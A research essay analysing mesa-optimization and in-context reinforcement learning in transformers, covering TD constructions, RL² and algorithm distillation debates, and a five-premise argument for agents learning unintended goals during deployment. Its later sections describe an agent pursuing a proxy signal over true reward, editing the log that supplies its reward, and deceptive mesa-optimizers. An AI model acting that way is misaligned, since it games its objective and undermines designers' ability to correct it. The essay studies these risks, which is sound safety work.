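Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, policies, plans or strategies. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer found during training by another optimizer, normally gradient descent. Its objective is called the mesa-objective, and the objective used to train it is called the base objective.

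The definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, not the system's behaviour, as Hubinger repeated in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and his co-authors count learning algorithms as optimizers because such algorithms search through possible parameters, so in-context TD is a candidate. The network could be a mesa-optimizer only if training had found its TD(0) weights. If someone had set them by hand, it would at most be an optimizer.

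A network that only estimates values by TD searches through value weights w, and its goal, if it has one, is accurate prediction. It predicts reward as a weather model predicts rainfall. If the reward at B in the two-state example changes from 1 to −1, the estimates approach −2/3 and −4/3, and nothing in the network favours the higher values over the lower ones.

A network could instead return improved policy weights to outside code. Suppose that column i of the prompt holds the return Gᵢ that followed an action and a vector gᵢ, the direction in which the policy's parameters θ would have to move to make that action more likely. A basic policy-gradient step is

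θ ← θ + (α/n) Σ Gᵢ gᵢ

One linear attention layer can compute this sum. If the last column has a 1 in the row for returns, Q can make each score equal to Gᵢ, and P can copy αgᵢ into the output. This network changes a policy in the direction of more reward, so it fits the definition about as well as ordinary gradient descent does. But the outside code computes the gᵢ, installs the new parameters and runs the policy, so the policy changes only if that code uses the network's output.

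The third case is an agent that learns and acts by itself, such as one trained by RL² or algorithm distillation. On the same reading, it is a mesa-optimizer if it improves by updating an internal policy or value estimate from the rewards in its context, but not if it only follows a rule such as "go back to where the last reward was", even if the returns are identical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that RL² and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, a similar paper from 2016, seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning work at the time.

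Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points out that the definition covers selection, in which a system searches among candidates, but excludes control, in which a system steers towards a target as it goes, as a thermostat does. An agent that adjusts its behaviour after each reward without comparing alternatives looks more like a controller. Demski considers both to be meaningful kinds of optimization. Control can matter just as much as selection to someone worried about where an agent steers.

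### Whether the missing objective matters

TD(0) fits the definition of an optimizer awkwardly, because its update is not in general the gradient of any function. Residual gradient has an explicit objective, the squared TD error. Under a strict reading, a network that implements residual gradient is therefore an optimizer and one that implements TD(0) is not, although both reach the same values in the two-state example. This distinction is little help in predicting what an agent using either method would do.

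The difficulty mostly goes away for an agent that acts. If the agent compares the estimated values of its available actions and takes the action with the highest one, it is searching a small space with the value estimate as its explicit objective, regardless of how it learned the estimate.

The lack of a fixed objective matters more for predicting where the updates lead. With a small enough step, gradient descent on a fixed function keeps reducing that function. TD(0) has no such guarantee when it learns from another policy's data, and its value estimates can move steadily away from the true values. An agent that acted on those estimates would be reward-driven in the sense that rewards enter every update, but it could still end up with less reward.

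### A broader use of the word

Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" for something milder. In their networks, which predict the next observation in a sequence, the mesa-objective is

L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

where Φ is a matrix that predicts each observation from the one before. They chose the term to stress that the network acquires the process through training. This is a fixed function for any given prompt, so it meets the demand for an explicit objective better than TD(0) does. But there are no rewards and no actions, and a network that minimises it only becomes better at prediction. They also designed a "mesa-layer", which solves a regularised version of this kind of problem exactly in one step. In that layer the optimization is built in, and training determines only which inputs and targets it applies to.

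*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) uses the term in the same way. It proves that a one-layer linear transformer, trained to predict the next element of a sequence, learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the distribution of the sequences' starting points meets a certain condition. The resulting mesa-optimizer recovers the true distribution of the data if and only if a stronger condition holds, so training can produce an optimizer that is not good enough for its task.

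On this broader use, a trained network that only estimates values by TD is a mesa-optimizer, and small ones already exist. The concern about agents depends on a longer argument:

1. A transformer can express reward-driven updates in its forward pass.
2. Training can select weights that perform them.
3. A deployed agent's context contains a signal that the update treats as reward.
4. The result of the update governs the agent's actions.
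5. That signal can differ from what the designers want.

If all five premises held for a single agent, it would learn during deployment, with its parameters frozen, to pursue something its designers did not intend. Evidence for each premise from a different system doesn't establish that all five hold together in one agent.

### From evaluating to choosing

Proofs support the first premise, but the TD constructions cover only evaluation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Lin and colleagues' constructions for control do choose actions, but the one for tasks with states is enormous. One could therefore accept every theorem about in-context TD and still doubt that a network of ordinary size can do more than predict.

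However, policy evaluation needs only small changes to support a simple form of control. Suppose each column describes a state-action pair, so that it holds φ(s, a), γφ(s′, a′) and R. Under a fixed policy, these pairs form a Markov reward process, so the same TD(0) weights estimate action values. The prompt then needs one query column for each available action, and the mask has to exclude all of these query columns from the mixture. If the output step picks the action with the highest estimate, the agent has performed one step of policy improvement. Its next transition is added to the context, and the following forward pass runs on the longer context.

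This agent would be crude because it does not explore and its estimates describe the mixture of policies that produced its history, which brings back the problems with off-policy data. But it shows that a small network can express a complete loop of learning and acting, so the first premise seems to hold.

### The dispute over RL² and algorithm distillation

Training produces weights that implement TD in small value networks when the tasks vary enough. For agents that act, there is no comparable match between trained and constructed weights. Alignment researchers have disagreed about how much to infer from these agents' behaviour.

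*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by the company Conjecture, argues that an agent could run such optimization, and lists four conditions for RL² to emerge. The agent's observations must correlate with reward and with its past actions, it must have a memory, and it must train on a distribution of tasks. The post argues that reinforcement learning meets these conditions by default. Even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent with no internal memory can sometimes use its environment as one.

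This shows that the conditions are common, but it uses the term too broadly. An agent that handles several starting positions in a maze it already knows has to adapt, but it can do so without an inner algorithm that learns from reward. The post concedes that its argument blurs the line between RL² and mere adaptation during a task.

*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a 2020 post by Adam Scholl on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, presented experiments in which recurrent networks kept improving at new bandit tasks after their weights were frozen. Several readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result follows from basic theory. When an agent cannot see which arm is best, the optimal policy depends on past rewards, so any successful training will produce a policy that appears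 to learn. He was happy to call this learning, but considered it approximately zero evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm. Hubinger agreed that the experiments were not new evidence of mesa-optimization, because they gave no information about the networks' internal structure.

Another commenter gave an example of how little might be inside: choose the option with the highest reward in the last ten steps 90% of the time, and choose at random otherwise. A reply pointed out that this rule is suboptimal, and that researchers in the field believe the networks track what an ideal Bayesian learner would track. But even ideal inference can be very simple. In the earlier two-armed bandit, where one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, let m go up by 1 for each reward from the first arm or failure of the second, and down by 1 for the opposite outcomes. The probability that the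 first arm is better is

4ᵐ/(1 + 4ᵐ)

A network that keeps this tally and picks the arm more likely to be better uses all the evidence it has, without comparing any plans.

Scholl's best reply drew on tasks other than bandits. He cited an experiment designed to test whether an agent was learning from past rewards alone or planning with a learned model. The researchers who ran it thought the result favoured planning. He also found it hard to see how an agent could find maze exits quickly without something like search. Both points make an inner search more likely, but they are inferences from behaviour.

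Part of the disagreement was about what counts as search. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", who sees search everywhere. Shah answered that on that view any generally intelligent policy would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make mesa-optimization more likely. Under a narrower definition, experiments can provide evidence, but researchers have to look inside the network.

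The same argument came up again with algorithm distillation. In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, Sam Marks writes that he was at first shocked by what seemed to be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. After reading further, he concluded that the training and test tasks were almost the same, and that going back to the last rewarded position would be enough for most of them. He would see strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a fairly general learning algorithm if an agent distilled only on finding a hidden position could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes.

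One commenter disagreed and would not have been surprised to find even a general algorithm. Generative models can imitate many kinds of agent, so a model trained on a learner's history might well imitate the learner. This argument supports the second premise for imitation, but it is weaker evidence about training on reward.

Conjecture regards learned planning as the real danger and RL² as a likely route to it. Its main theoretical argument starts from the policy that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. An agent could approximate this policy by sampling a few possible tasks, working out the best action in each and combining the results, which resembles planning. But an agent trained on reward should choose differently. If it is 80% sure that the first of two arms is better and has one pull left, choosing that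 arm with 80% probability earns 0.61 on average, while choosing it with certainty earns 0.68. The reward-trained agent still has to weigh actions across possible tasks, so its calculation also resembles planning. Conjecture acknowledges, though, that a network could learn shortcuts that approximate the whole calculation at once.

The second premise is therefore well supported for small networks that predict values, plausible for agents trained to imitate a learner, and open for agents trained on reward.

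### What could serve as reward after deployment

Laskin and colleagues gave their agents a reward signal, but many deployed systems have none. If the reward row contains only zeros, a network with the TD(0) weights outputs zero for every state, no matter how many layers it has, so removing the rewards seems to turn off the update.

It would do so only if the update depended on that row. A network receives reward as just another number in its input. If another observation predicted reward throughout training, such as a score on a screen or a message that a test had passed, an early layer could convert it into an internal reward signal for later layers to use. This is why Conjecture requires only observations that correlate with reward. A coding agent that reads test results, or a language model given scores for its earlier attempts, has many observations in its context that could serve this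 purpose.

Researchers can test whether a network treats one of these signals as reward by raising the signal after one action and leaving everything else in the context unchanged. If the network does treat it as reward, the agent should become more likely to repeat that action, or actions that lead to the same situation. Song and colleagues' test with zeroed rewards shows that language models can depend on such a signal, though not necessarily through a TD-like update.

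### When the update controls behaviour

If an agent's returns rise while its parameters are frozen, something computed from the context must be changing its actions, but that computation may not be a reward-driven update. An agent could estimate values accurately and still choose its actions another way, such as by imitating how a learner would act at the next stage of its progress.

A computation that never affects the output receives no gradient, so training does not push the network to develop it. If an agent trained only to choose actions contains a working TD update, its actions therefore probably depended on that update in at least some training situations. This argument is weaker for agents that also have a value output, as in A3C, because the value loss alone pushes the network to compute values.

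The evidence here comes from different systems than the evidence for the first two premises. The networks whose weights match TD don't choose actions. The distilled agents do, but their internal algorithm is unknown. In Llama, removing features that track TD errors changes the model's choices. This is the closest evidence to a link between TD computation and action, although those features may not be part of a TD update.

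What an agent learns in context also lasts only while the relevant experience remains in that context. In the discussion under Marks's post, one contributor expected capabilities from in-context reinforcement learning to be negligible compared with those from ordinary training, and repeated this about two years later. Longer contexts weaken this objection, as does external memory that lets an agent save what it has learned.

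### Two signals that part after training

Hubinger and colleagues give the standard illustration of the fifth premise. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, and we can't tell which from its training performance.

In-context learning seems to avoid this problem when the reward itself is in the prompt. One commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argued that training selected the inner algorithm because it served the outer objective, so the two should stay recognisably alike. If circumstances changed, he argued, feedback to the outer algorithm would gradually correct the inner one. He added that this assumes the weights are not frozen, but in this setting they are frozen.

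A small change to the TD(0) construction shows how the two could differ from the start. Suppose the prompt has a reward row R and another row X, and that throughout training the two are equal. R might be the designers' own rating of the agent's work, and X a counter on its screen. The part of P that reads and writes these two rows is

```
              reads R   reads X
writes to R      a         b
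writes to X      a         b
```

with a + b = 1 and zeros elsewhere in P. Q is the same as before, with an extra row and column of zeros. Each layer adds the same amount to both rows of a column, so the weighted sum a × (R row) + b × (X row) plays the part that the bottom row played in the original proof. It always holds the current TD errors for the reward

aR + bX

R = X on every training prompt, so any a and b that add up to 1 give the same output, R.

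Training cannot distinguish the intended signal from its rival either. The two rows start equal and receive equal changes, so a and b always multiply the same number and get the same update. Training can bring a + b to a suitable value, but a − b keeps its random initial value. If a and b start close to zero, as the parameters did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, both end up near 0.5. A penalty on large weights would push them towards exactly 0.5. The network would therefore learn a roughly equal mixture of the two signals.

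Now suppose that in deployment the signals part. The agent can do useful work, which gives R = 1 and X = 0, or press a faulty button, which gives R = 0 and X = 3. Each choice ends the task, and the agent has already tried both. With separate features for the two choices and enough layers, their estimated values approach these numbers:

| a | b | Value of working | Value of the button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
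| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Work |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Button |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Button |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Button |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | Work |

Any setting with b above 0.25 favours the button, including one that gives most of its weight to the true reward. The last setting makes the agent avoid raising the counter even when raising it would do no harm, but it too fits the training data perfectly. In every row the learning algorithm works correctly, and the agent gets better at obtaining the signal that its weights define as reward.

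However, X and R rarely match perfectly. If they differ in even some training tasks, a network with b ≠ 0 makes value errors proportional to b, which training tends to reduce. Designers can use this by varying X independently of R. That works for any quantity they think of, but not for one they overlook or one that matches reward in every environment they can build.

A network with a = 1 may still behave badly, because it treats whatever appears in the reward row as reward. If users' ratings replace the designers' ratings after deployment, it will learn to please users. If the agent can edit the log that fills the row, and has done so once, the edit raises the estimated value of the actions that led to it. The fifth premise can therefore hold either because the weights read the wrong signal or because they read the correct signal but its source has changed.

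### Objectives in the prompt and objectives in the weights

In all the settings in the table, the rewards come from the prompt, and the weights determine only which rows count and by how much. A network could also store an objective in its weights. If training always rewarded the same kind of state, an early layer could compute u·φ(s) for a fixed vector u and pass this on as the reward, ignoring R and X. The network would still learn in context how to reach such states, but no reward in the prompt could change which states it favoured.

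Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for more sophisticated systems. A mesa-optimizer can internalise the base objective, so that its own objective comes to match it, or it can have an objective that "points to" what it has learned about the base objective. They note that the second kind may take less information to specify because the environment supplies part of it. The parallel is loose, because their second case involves a model of the base objective, which is much more than a row of numbers. The parallel also doesn't support their further concern about deception, in which a system behaves well to avoid modification, because nothing in the TD constructions represents the training process or the network's own future.

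If an agent reads its objective from the prompt, designers can correct the objective by changing the prompt, but anyone else who can write to the prompt, including the agent, can change it too. A stored objective is harder to tamper with, but also harder to correct. Which kind of objective training produces should depend on the tasks. Wang and colleagues gave every task new random rewards, so no single stored u could have worked. An agent trained on one game with one scoring rule does not need to read the rewards.

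Experimenters can test whether a network learns from the rewards in its prompt or follows a stored objective by changing those rewards. If every reward changes sign, a network with the TD(0) weights reverses its preferences because all its estimates change sign too, while a network with a stored objective keeps its preferences. For an agent distilled in Dark Room, where rewards are always 0 or 1, swapping the two values would keep the inputs familiar. The agent should then come to avoid the goal square if it learned from the reward signal, but keep looking for it if it had stored the objective "find the hidden goal".
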